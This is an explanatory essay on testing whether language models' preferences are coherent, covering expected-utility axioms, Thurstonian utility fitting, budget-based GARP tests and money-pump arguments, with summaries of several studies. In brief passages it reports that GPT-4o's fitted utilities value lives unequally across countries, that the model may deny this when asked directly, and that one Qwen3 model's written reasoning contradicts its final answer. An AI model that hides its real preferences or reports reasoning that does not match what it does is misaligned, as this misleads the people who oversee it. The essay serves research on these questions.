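# Choosing a standard for judging whether an AI's preferences are coherent

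## Preferences, the axioms of expected utility, and what a standard is for

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will answer when asked which of two outcomes they prefer. Researchers now ask them thousands of these questions and check whether the answers are coherent. The usual standard is the axioms of expected utility, a short list of rules from decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices should fit together. Economists and mathematicians worked out the axioms in the middle of the twentieth century with human choosers in mind. By this standard, a model is coherent if its answers obey the axioms. Researchers disagree about whether this is the right standard for either people or machines.

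The smallest case in which a model's choices don't fit together has three options. When a researcher offers the options two at a time, the model picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. What, if anything, is wrong with these choices?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) collects three arguments against circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The first is that a trader could charge a model with these preferences a small fee for each swap around the circle, leaving it with the option it started with and less money (a money pump). The second comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who thought that circular preferences conflict with the meaning of "preference", just as "longer than" would not measure length if it ran in a circle. The third is that circular preferences give no guidance to someone who has to choose one of the three options,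 because for each option there is another they prefer.

Still, preferences that each look reasonable can easily form a cycle. In an example by Schumm, an agent compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, and in each comparison she finds the balls of the other two colours equally attractive. The axioms constrain preferences held at one moment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* stresses, so a person who changes her mind between Monday and Tuesday has not contradicted herself. It is not obvious what counts as one moment for a language model. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) sampled each answer independently, so no answer could affect another, but the same trained network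 produced all of them.

### The four axioms

A preference relation records which of two options an agent ranks higher, or that it ranks them equally. The options can be outcomes or lotteries, which are gambles over outcomes. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern placed four conditions on such a relation. The examples below follow a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam.

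- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Someone who cannot say whether losing the pyramids of Giza would be worse than losing the giant panda, and who would not call the losses equal either, violates it.
- Transitivity: preferring x to y and y to z requires preferring x to z. Since the traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, she must prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam.
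- Continuity: if one option lies between two others in the ranking, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as the middle one. There must be some chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the other prize, that the traveller finds just as good as Bangkok for certain.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, at the same odds, leaves their ranking unchanged. The traveller must prefer a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam to a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam.

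Continuity looks least plausible when one of the outcomes is death. Many people think they would not accept any chance of dying for $10. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing a road carries a small chance of death.

Completeness permits indifference, which makes it easy to misread. An agent that found every option equally good would satisfy it. Experimenters who want to quantify completeness therefore tend to measure something else. Mazeika and colleagues use the confidence with which a model picks one option over the other, so the indifferent agent would score very low. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, use the probability that the model replies with one of the labels on offer, so a model that answered "A" to everything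 would get a perfect score.

### What the axioms buy

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over gambles obey all four axioms if and only if there is a way to give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always ranks gambles by their expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ)

Here L is a gamble that yields outcome o₁ with probability p₁, outcome o₂ with probability p₂, and so on, and u(o) is the utility of outcome o. A result of this form is called a representation theorem. The three-option cycle has no such representation, because no numbers can satisfy u(x) > u(y) > u(z) > u(x).

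The numbers come from preferences over gambles. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and suppose the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is then 3/4. If the scale ran from 1 to 5 instead, Bangkok's utility would be 4, and the numbers would describe her preferences equally well. Utility is unique only up to the choice of scale and starting point, like temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

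This limits what a fitted utility can tell us. Cardiff is worth a third more than Bangkok on the first scale and a quarter more on the second, so neither ratio means anything. Ratios between gaps do stay the same when the scale changes. On both scales, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. Utility levels also can't be compared between agents. The theorem does not rule out two models having identical preferences over every gamble but differing enormously in how much anything matters to them.

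A weaker result needs only completeness and transitivity. If preferences over a finite set of options satisfy both axioms, we can give the options numbers that reproduce their ranking, though the distances between the numbers carry no information. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences "coherent" if they are complete and transitive, and test for expected utility separately, so "coherent" in their paper does not imply independence.

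These theorems are attractive for testing AI because they are "if and only if" results. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), an econometrician's proposal for checking and training models, uses relatives of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem that apply to a finite set of answers. (The original theorem assumes preferences over every possible gamble, and its continuity axiom has no content for a finite list.) If a model's answers pass such a test, some objective fits them, and no further test of the same answers could show that the model is irrational by that standard. The test requires only the model's answers, with no answer key. The theorems don't require the agent to calculate utilities or to have a sensible objective.

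### Where a model's preferences come from

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgment that explains choices. If preference is just choice, anyone who has to pick something automatically has complete preferences. But if it is a judgment, people can pick an option without preferring it, so their preferences may be incomplete.

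Language models often seem to state no preference between two options. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them reply that the two were equal or that it depends. Between 48.2% and 100% of replies, depending on the model, were one of those two answers. A forced-choice prompt, which makes the model pick one of two options and allows no tie or refusal, would have recorded a preference every time.

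Researchers don't yet agree on what "stated" and "revealed" preferences mean for models. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) use "stated" for the principles a model articulates in reply to general prompts and "revealed" for the pattern of its decisions in concrete scenarios. Mazeika and colleagues ask a model which of two states of the world it would prefer and call the answer a stated preference, while Buchanan and Foster ask which of two portfolios it would choose and call the answer a revealed preference. These two experiments are more alike than the labels suggest, since in both the model's "choice" is an "A" or a "B" given in reply to a description.

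That letter is also a draw from a distribution. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws a token accordingly. One of Buchanan and Foster's illustrations offers portfolio A, with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, against portfolio B, with 12% and 20%. If a and b are the scores of the two letters and no other token gets appreciable weight, then

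P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/τ))

where τ, the temperature, sets how much randomness enters the draw. With A one point ahead, the model answers A 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% of the time at 0.5, and practically always as the temperature approaches zero. Buchanan and Foster prove that this procedure is identical to a random utility model, a model of choice in which the utilities, or the ranking, vary from one choice to the next. Economists have long used such models for people, whose utilities they have to infer. In a model with public weights, researchers can read the scores directly. With the closed models of the large companies they have to ask the same question many times and count.

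This affects how to interpret the opening case. Suppose a model's scores put x one point above y and y one point above z, in every question and at a temperature of 1. It will pick x over y 73% of the time, y over z 73% of the time, and x over z 88% of the time. If a researcher asks each question once, the three answers will form a cycle in about 13% of trials, even though the scores are not circular. If she asks each question fifty times and uses the majority answer, she will almost never see a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues therefore record how often a model picks each option, swapping the order of the options half the time, and fit a bell curve of utilities to each outcome instead of a single number. A cycle among those frequencies would be much stronger evidence of incoherence than a cycle among three single replies.

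### Two kinds of norm and three uses for a verdict

All four axioms are coherence norms, which are rules about how an agent's choices or beliefs must fit together, whatever they are about. An ecological norm judges a way of deciding by how well it serves the agent's aims in a given environment. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, observe that psychologists often treat a single coherence rule, such as transitivity, as enough to evaluate behaviour, and Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, contrasts the two approaches by name. Anyone can check transitivity from three answers without knowing anything about x, y or z, but an ecological judgment requires a specified aim and environment. The two kinds of norm can also disagree. A foraging animal may do best with intransitive choices if the food available now helps predict what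 will be available next, and an animal with a consistent ranking of foods may starve because it looks for them in the wrong place.

Which standard to apply depends partly on what the judgment is for. Mazeika and colleagues want to know whether language models have values at all. They found that larger models' preferences fit a utility function better, and concluded that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense". Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reply that philosophers have often thought such representations are easy to obtain. The reply has force, because a program that always picks whichever word comes first in the alphabet has complete and transitive preferences over all the words in the dictionary, and so has a utility function, but nobody would say it values the words it picks. Ajayi and colleagues therefore also require that a model that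 prefers A to B keep preferring A when they strengthen whatever made A attractive. Even the most capable models they tested often failed to do this.

Other researchers want to predict failures. Buchanan and Foster worry that if a model's financial choices for a client run in a cycle, a counterparty could drain the client's money. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They define "error-incoherence" as the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and one whose error comes entirely from variation scores 1.

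This differs from coherence in the axioms' sense, and a model can have one entirely without the other. A model that always repeats the preference cycle x, y, z is perfectly predictable but easy to exploit. The difference probably explains two findings that otherwise look contradictory. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, checked models' answers against each other and found that models obey the axioms more often when they reason before answering. Hägele and colleagues checked answers against a correct answer and found that the longer models reason, the larger the share of their error that is erratic.

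The remaining use of a standard is to judge advice. Tak and colleagues have this partly in mind, since companies increasingly promote language models as decision engines for hiring, healthcare and economic judgment. But a model's coherence does little to show that its advice is good. Andrews says that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and utilities. Even models whose beliefs and utilities are reasonable can recommend different things. Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve models they studied were averse to risk but to different degrees, so the same menu leads to different portfolios depending on which model a client asks. Each recommendation could come from a faultless utility function, but whether it is good advice depends on how much risk the client can bear.

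A standard that suits one of these uses may therefore be wrong for another, and completeness is the clearest example. Suppose a patient asks a model to choose between a treatment that prolongs life and one that spares pain, without saying which matters more to her. "It depends" is probably the best reply available. But it is useless to a researcher trying to rank the model's own values, because it doesn't favour either treatment, and Mahajan and colleagues left such replies out of their rankings for this reason. Someone grading the model as an adviser would want to count them in its favour.

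## How language models are tested for coherent preferences

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a single utility function could account for a model's choices across very different subjects, using 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some are small and personal ("You receive a kayak"), some are chores, such as spending three hours translating legal documents, and some are world events, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid strike. They showed the model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B".

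Mazeika and colleagues asked the model each question 20 times at a temperature of 1, ten times with the two outcomes in each order. They pooled the answers from both orders, so a model that always answers "A" is counted as choosing each outcome half the time. They interpret this as indifference, but other researchers dispute that interpretation.

A set of 500 outcomes has 124,750 possible pairs, and asking a model about all of them would be expensive. Mazeika and colleagues ask about 8,965 pairs, or 7%, which still takes about 180,000 answers per model. They start with a few random comparisons, roughly estimate each outcome's utility, and then mostly compare outcomes whose estimated utilities are close and that the model has seldom seen. Comparing outcomes with very different utilities would reveal little, because the answer is easy to predict. They check the result on a separate set of randomly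 drawn pairs.

### From answers to utilities

The next step is to fit a Thurstonian model, a kind of random utility model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone developed in the 1920s for human judgments. Each outcome o gets a bell curve of utilities with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). To choose between two outcomes, the agent in effect draws a utility from each curve and picks the outcome with the higher draw. The probability that it picks x over y is then

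P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z.

Suppose $5,000 has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.20, and a kayak has a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.16. The means differ by 0.6, and the square root of the summed variances is also 0.6, so z is 1 and the probability of picking the money is Φ(1), or 84%. The model should therefore pick the money in about 17 of 20 answers. If both variances were four times as large, z would be 0.5 and the probability 69%, or about 14 answers in 20. A computer searches for the 1,000 numbers (a mean and a variance for each outcome) that give probabilities closest to the frequencies in the model's answers.

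The formula gives x more than a 50% chance exactly when x has the higher mean. Any fitted utilities therefore predict majority choices that follow a single ranking, so if a model reliably cycles among three options, they must get at least one of those choices wrong. The standard is that the model's majority answers should be complete and transitive, and a model fails to the extent that the fitted utilities predict its other choices badly.

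For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the fitted utilities correctly predicted the majority choice in 92.0% of the separate test pairs, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answers at random. The accuracy score counts only which outcome the model picked more often, so it tests the ranking of outcomes but is a weak test of the distances between them. No set score marks a model's preferences as coherent, and the importance of the remaining 8% is hard to judge without knowing how many of those pairs were near-ties.

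Mazeika and colleagues also report two simpler measures. The first is average confidence, which they use as a proxy for completeness. It was 90.3% for GPT-4o and 58.7% for the random answerer. (The random figure is above 50% because 20 coin flips rarely split evenly.) The second is the chance that three outcomes picked at random form a cycle. They say this falls below 1% in the largest models, but they report GPT-4o's rate as a logarithm of −1.61, which is about 2.5% if the base is 10, as in their chart. The random answerer's rate would then be about 33%. Cycles are rare in the large models either way, but the rate seems not to be below 1% for GPT-4o, one of the most capable models in the study.

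The study covered 23 models, 18 with public weights and 5 without, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 and several sizes of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. All date from 2024 or earlier, and researchers didn't repeat the work on newer models until 2026. Mazeika and colleagues say that coherence "emerges with scale", and they measure scale by a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school and university subjects. The correlation between that score and the accuracy of the fitted utilities is 0.76. More capable models may have more settled values, or they may be better at understanding the questions, and the correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

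Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate an outcome's utility from the model's internal activations. In the smallest Llama model they tested, with one billion parameters, the probes predicted choices little better than chance. In a 70-billion-parameter model, they were nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities. So in larger models, something that tracks the ranking is present when the model processes a single outcome, with nothing to compare it to. That is at least some reason to think the ranking isn't an artifact of the A-or-B format.

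*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested transitivity more narrowly, using choice experiments that psychologists designed for people. It compared the answers of ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 against two statistical models of transitive choice. The answers generally satisfied transitivity, and the only violations came from versions with additional training as chat assistants. Mazeika and colleagues mostly tested chat models, so their results don't show whether that training makes preferences more or less orderly.

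### Gambles, means to ends and open questions

To test for expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues added gambles to the list of outcomes. Explicit gambles state the odds, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0. Implicit gambles leave the model to estimate the odds. For example, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" should be the average utility of the possible winners, weighted by how likely each is. For both kinds, the researchers fit a utility to the gamble as they do for any other outcome, then compare it with the expected utility calculated from the gamble's possible results. The expected utility formula is the norm, and the gap between the two values measures how far a model departs from it.

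The gap shrinks as models improve. Its correlation with MMLU score is −0.87 for explicit gambles and −0.68 for implicit ones. But in the chart for explicit gambles, the average gap never falls much below 0.3, on a scale where the fitted utilities run from about −3 to 3.

A gap of this kind does not by itself show that a model violates independence. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the distances between utilities come from preferences over gambles, but in a Thurstonian model they come from how reliably the agent picks one outcome over another, so the distances could differ. For example, the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If all her variances are equal and she picks Cardiff over Bangkok exactly as often as she picks Bangkok over Amsterdam, the Thurstonian fit will put Bangkok halfway between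 the other two, at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gamble also gets 0.5, because she picks it over Bangkok half the time. But the expected utility of its prizes on this scale is 0.75, so she fails the test by 0.25 even though her preferences over gambles may satisfy all four axioms.

This makes the shrinking gap more impressive, since shrinking it takes more than satisfying the axioms, but it also makes the remaining gap harder to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues originally wrote in *Utility Engineering* that complete and transitive preferences fix utilities up to a choice of scale and starting point. The final version, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, correctly says that such preferences fix only the order of the utilities, not the distances between them. It also replaces the original measure of fit, a statistical loss, with the accuracy figures above, which are easier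 to compare with guessing.

A related test measures whether models value things as means to an end. It uses 20 small stories. In one, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion and a 30% chance of burning out if he works hard, and the chances are 20% and 80% if he doesn't. If a model values Bob's hard work for what it leads to, its utilities for the starting points should match the probability-weighted value of the endings. More capable models came closer to this, though the correlation was weaker (−0.56). The match was much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic odds, under which hard work made promotion less likely. They take this as evidence that the models' utilities reflect how the world usually works.

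Finally, they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston the model would save from a fire. They then checked whether the model named the painting with the highest fitted utility. The standard is utility maximisation, so any other answer counts as a failure. The largest models named their top-rated option more than 60% of the time, well above chance with so many options, which shows that the utilities carry over from A-or-B questions to free text. But a model that names another option in up to 40% of cases does not maximise utility consistently, and the test measures only what the model says it would do.

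Once a model has a utility function, researchers can use it to calculate trade-offs they never asked the model about. Mazeika and colleagues do this for human lives, and use similar methods to study how models discount future money. For lives, they fit a curve of the form U(N) = a·ln(N) + b to the utility of N lives in each country, then find the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves give equal utility. By this calculation, GPT-4o would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They say the model may deny valuing lives unequally if asked directly. Comparisons between models need more caution because the questions don't specify a common starting point. For example, a model that believed doctors had already cured cancer might assign low utility to "cancer has been cured" even if it cared about cancer as much as any other model.

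### Choosing from a budget

Economists have an older test for whether a utility function exists, which they developed to study shoppers. The shopper gets a budget and a list of prices, buys whatever she likes, and then repeats this at different prices.

Suppose a model has 10 points to spend on meat and tomatoes. In the first question, meat costs 1 point per unit and tomatoes cost 2, and the model buys 2 units of meat and 4 of tomatoes. In the second question, the prices are swapped, and it buys 4 units of meat and 2 of tomatoes. Each basket uses the whole budget. But at the first prices, the second basket would have cost only 8 points, so the model could have bought it plus two more units of meat. If more food is better, choosing the first basket means the model must prefer it to the second. At the second prices, the first basket would have cost 8 points, so by the same reasoning the model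 must prefer the second basket to the first.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out contradictions like this one. In question i, the agent faces prices pᵢ and chooses basket xᵢ, while basket xⱼ would have cost pᵢ·xⱼ. If pᵢ·xⱼ ≤ pᵢ·xᵢ, the choice reveals that the agent likes xᵢ at least as much as xⱼ, and these comparisons can form chains. GARP requires that if a chain leads from xᵢ to xⱼ, the agent never chose xⱼ when xᵢ was strictly cheaper.

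Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function accounts for all of them. (Concave means, roughly, that a mixture of two equally good baskets is at least as good as either.) As Andrews explains, this is also equivalent to the existence of numbers uᵢ and positive numbers λᵢ such that, for every pair of questions,

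uⱼ − uᵢ ≤ λᵢ · (pᵢ·xⱼ − pᵢ·xᵢ)

A computer can check this quickly, and we can check the two baskets by hand. The first question requires u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and the second requires u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

Few human shoppers satisfy GARP perfectly, so economists usually report how badly a shopper violates it. The most common measure is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives a score of 1 to a shopper who satisfies GARP. It counts a revealed preference only if the rejected basket would have cost no more than a fraction e of the budget. The index is the largest e at which no contradictions remain. Each rejected basket in the example cost 80% of the budget, so the model scores 0.8.

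The norm behind this test is that an agent ranks baskets of goods, prefers more to less, and always buys the best basket it can afford. The norm doesn't include the independence axiom, so a model can pass without maximising expected utility, even when the "goods" are risky assets. Andrews describes a stricter test, which checks whether one set of beliefs and one utility function jointly explain an agent's purchases under uncertainty, and found no sign that anyone had run it on a language model.

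Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) were the first to give a language model the budget test, in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which powered ChatGPT at the time. In each of 25 questions, the model divided 100 points between two goods at randomly generated prices. The test had four versions, each with a different pair of goods: two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for oneself and money for a stranger, and meat and tomatoes. They ran each version 100 times, for a total of 10,000 decisions, and gave the same tasks to 347 Americans. GPT's average index was above 0.997 in every version, higher than the human average.

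How hard this test is to pass depends on its power, the chance that it detects an inconsistent chooser. Andrews writes that Chen and colleagues showed that the test has enough power for their purposes. A common way to check power is to simulate shoppers who buy at random and count how many violate GARP, but random shoppers are the easiest to detect. A program that always spends half its points on each good satisfies GARP perfectly, and so does one that spends everything on whichever good is cheaper. Neither program uses any information about what the goods are. If GPT was following a simple rule like these, its near-perfect score would be weak evidence of rationality.

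Having only two goods weakens the test in another way. With two goods, whenever there is a longer cycle of revealed preferences, two purchases also contradict each other directly, so checking chains adds nothing to checking pairs. The x, y, z cycle, in which each pair of choices is consistent but the three together conflict, can't arise. Andrews recommends richer budgets for this kind of test, since data from models are much cheaper to collect than data from people.

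The index can equal 1 despite a violation if a rejected basket would have cost exactly the whole budget, though Andrews proves that randomly drawn prices avoid this under fairly mild conditions. Echenique (2021) raises a deeper objection in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, giving an example in which the score improves as the shopper's preferences become less stable. He also notes that scores depend on which budgets the shopper faced, so comparing a score of 0.99 in one experiment with 0.95 in another may not show who is more consistent.

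*The emergence of economic rationality of GPT*, by Chen and colleagues, reports that GPT's choices became substantially less consistent when the question format changed. In the main experiment, the researchers gave prices in the form "1 point = X units". GPT's consistency scores fell when they wrote "Y points = 1 unit" instead, or offered 11 ready-made baskets. People's scores also fell, but by much less. The scores measure how well answers within a single format fit together, so GPT's lower scores suggest that it had relied on a rule for handling the original format.

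Afriat's theorem is about one agent, but a language model can play many characters, so it may be unclear whose choices a test is checking. Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions and requiring consistency only within that role, because it isn't clear that a model's choices as a retiree and as a grocery shopper should agree. Assigning a role may itself affect the results, though. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment by Wen in which personas such as "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP.

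### One axiom at a time

Tak and colleagues test the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms separately. They let the model reply "A", "B" or "Indifferent" to each question and always take its most probable next token, so its replies don't vary randomly between runs.

| Axiom | Questions | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The same pair in both orders, such as $100 today or $105 tomorrow | Declining to compare the options, or changing the answer with the order |
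| Transitivity | All three pairs from a set of three options | A cycle |
| Continuity | $20 for certain, or a gamble between $30 and $10, with the chance of $30 rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points | Switching between the sure sum and the gamble more than once |
| Independence | Two gambles, then the same two mixed with a third | A reversal of the ranking |

Models that reason before answering did better both overall and in the breakdown by axiom. The models included Qwen3, whose reasoning users can switch on and off, and Olmo 3, which comes in reasoning and non-reasoning versions. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning often fail "even basic rationality requirements", and that economists shouldn't fit utility functions to their answers. Prompts and internal interventions that made the models act angry, sad, joyful or afraid modestly reduced compliance with the axioms.

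The four tests differ in how closely they match their axioms. The completeness test mostly measures order effects. A model fails it by answering "A" both before and after the two options are swapped, whereas Mazeika and colleagues would count the same behaviour as indifference, which completeness permits. Tak and colleagues' interpretation is better supported in their own experiment, because their model could have replied "Indifferent" and didn't.

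How well a test can detect intransitive preferences depends largely on the options it offers. One set used to test models consists of telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that results in a death, and staying silent, which also results in a death. A model that prefers the lie to both alternatives can't produce a cycle, however it ranks the other two. Most models will presumably prefer the lie, so this set would rarely reveal intransitive preferences.

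The continuity test can pass an agent that violates continuity. An agent might refuse every gamble between $30 and $10 in favour of a sure $20, however good the odds, but take $30 when it is certain. No such gamble is exactly as good to it as $20, so it violates the axiom. Yet it passes the test because it switches only once, between a 95% and a 100% chance of $30. The test actually checks that better odds never make a gamble less attractive. This requirement is sensible and resembles the monotonicity that Buchanan and Foster found in every model they studied, but it is a different axiom from continuity.

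In the continuity and independence tests, Tak and colleagues also tell the model to maximise its monetary gain, because the tests require a known ranking of the prizes. The model can therefore pass by calculating expected values, and it may fail because it gets the arithmetic wrong or doesn't follow the instruction. One independence question offers a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases, so the first option is clearly better. Reasoning unsurprisingly helps with questions like this, but the improvement is weak evidence that the model has preferences of its own that satisfy independence.

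A model's written reasoning can contradict its answer, which is another reason for caution. When Tak and colleagues asked the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to choose between $20 and $30, it reasoned at length that an AI can't receive money and that the right reply was therefore "Indifferent". It then answered "B", the $30 option. A scorer who sees only the letter would record a sensible preference for more money.

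A model can also do well on these tests and still price things incoherently. Tak and colleagues asked the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, with reasoning switched on, for the most it would pay for items such as a mug or a notebook, and the least it would accept to sell them. On average it would pay up to $7.89 and sell for as little as $5.17. A trader could sell it an item at the higher price, buy it back at the lower one, and gain $2.72 each time. People tend to make the opposite error, demanding more for a mug they own than they would pay for it. They may miss some good trades as a result, but nobody can profit by repeatedly selling them an item and buying it back.

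## The case for coherence as the standard

Defenders of coherence often start from losses like the $2.72 that a trader could take from Qwen3 on each mug. The model would lose this money because its answers about what a mug is worth are inconsistent, which can happen even if its tastes are ordinary and its beliefs are true.

### Money pumps

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the extra prestige outweighs $500 in salary. But she prefers C to A, because C pays $1,000 more. She starts with A, and the dean offers to switch her to C for a $20 bribe, then to B for another $20, then back to A for another $20. She accepts each time and ends up with her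 original contract and $60 less, and the dean can then repeat the same offers.

This simple pump works only if each of her preferences is worth at least $20 to her, her preferences don't change along the way, and she treats each offer as if it were the last. Gustafsson thinks the last condition makes the pump unconvincing. Suppose she knows that the dean will make these three offers and will stop if she refuses one. If she accepted B, she would then pay for A and end up with her original contract and $60 less. She would rather stop at C with $20 less, so she buys C and refuses the next offer. She avoids being exploited and keeps a contract she prefers to her original one.

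Gustafsson's answer is to change the order of the offers. She still holds A, and the dean now explains the whole scheme in advance:

1. She can pay $20 to keep A and receive no more offers.
2. If she refuses, she can swap A for B at no charge, and the offers end there.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap A for C at no charge, or keep A.

At the last offer she would take C, since she prefers it to A. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between B and C, and she would take B. So at the first offer she is choosing between B and A with $20 less. She prefers A to B by more than $20, so she pays. Yet she could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers, as someone who ranked the contracts A, B, C would have done. By adding rounds, Gustafsson extends the scheme until she pays more than $1,000,000, provided her preferences stay the same when every contract improves by a small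 amount such as a penny.

The order matters because backward reasoning can require an agent to trust itself too much. In another of Gustafsson's schemes, the dean repeats the offers she rejects. That scheme works only if she expects to choose rationally even after making a mistake. In the version above, paying the $20 ends the scheme, so she doesn't need that confidence.

The argument also relies on several other assumptions. She knows the whole scheme, and she would pay some price for anything she prefers. Knowingly paying for something you could have kept for free is irrational. Only the options still open to her at each point should affect her choice. And if a set of preferences would force an agent into an irrational choice in even one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

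The assumption about open options is the easiest to dispute. An agent that could commit in advance to refusing every offer would keep A for free, though Gustafsson argues that this solution has its own problems. A developer can at least try it easily with software, by instructing a model never to pay for something it already has. The instruction would stop the dean from profiting, but the model's preferences would still be cyclic.

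The assumption about possible situations limits what the argument can show. Gustafsson says he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects, so it doesn't matter to him whether anyone like the dean exists. He concludes that the preferences are irrational, not that an agent who has them will lose money. He also builds money pumps against violations of completeness and independence, but for continuity he finds only something close to one.

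He adds that losing to someone who knows more than you isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality. A language model that answers each money-pump question in a fresh conversation can't know what the trader will offer next, so it is in the position of the academic who treats each offer as the last. A fair test would describe the whole scheme to the model before the first trade.

### Whether any objective fits the choices

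People attribute goals to one another mainly to explain behaviour. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of getting out of bed. If you got up, it makes no sense to claim that your desire to stay in bed was stronger than your sense of duty, unless there is some further explanation. Similarly, if no set of goals would account for a model's choices, we have little reason to say that it is pursuing one.

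The axioms give this idea a precise test. If an agent violates one of them, its choices do not maximise the expected value of any utility function. Showing this takes only the easier direction of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which is that any agent that maximises expected utility satisfies the axioms.

A positive verdict also requires a claim that the theorem does not prove, namely that the utility function fitted to an agent's preferences is the agent's true one. In the usual argument, as Schwarz sets it out, a rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, so by the theorem some utility function represents them. That function is the agent's true utility function, so a rational agent ranks gambles by their expected utility. The claim that the fitted function is the true one fails for the program that always picks the alphabetically first word.

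Andrews recommends checking whether any objective fits a model's choices before asking which ones do. He sees his tests as complementary to the utility fitting of Mazeika and colleagues, which he thinks is most useful when a model is coherent enough to have a utility function.

"Any objective" always means any objective of a certain kind, though. Suppose a model can buy wet claims, which each pay $100 if tomorrow is wet, and dry claims, which each pay $100 if it is dry. In the first question, a wet claim costs 2 points and a dry claim costs 1, and the model spends 10 points on 4 wet claims and 2 dry ones. In the second, both cost 1 point, and it spends 30 points on 10 wet claims and 20 dry ones. These purchases satisfy GARP because the second basket would have cost 40 points in the first question, more than the 10 the model spent. So some utility function over baskets accounts for them.

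But no expected-utility maximiser who is averse or neutral to risk would make both purchases. It would buy more wet claims than dry ones at double the price only if it thought wet weather at least twice as likely as dry, and it would buy more dry claims at equal prices only if it thought dry weather at least as likely as wet. Andrews's strictest test, from a 2015 theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, catches such contradictions. Language models may well produce them. Andrews cites a 2026 study in which Yamin and colleagues asked models for probabilities in decision tasks and found that the stated probabilities didn't fully explain the models' choices.

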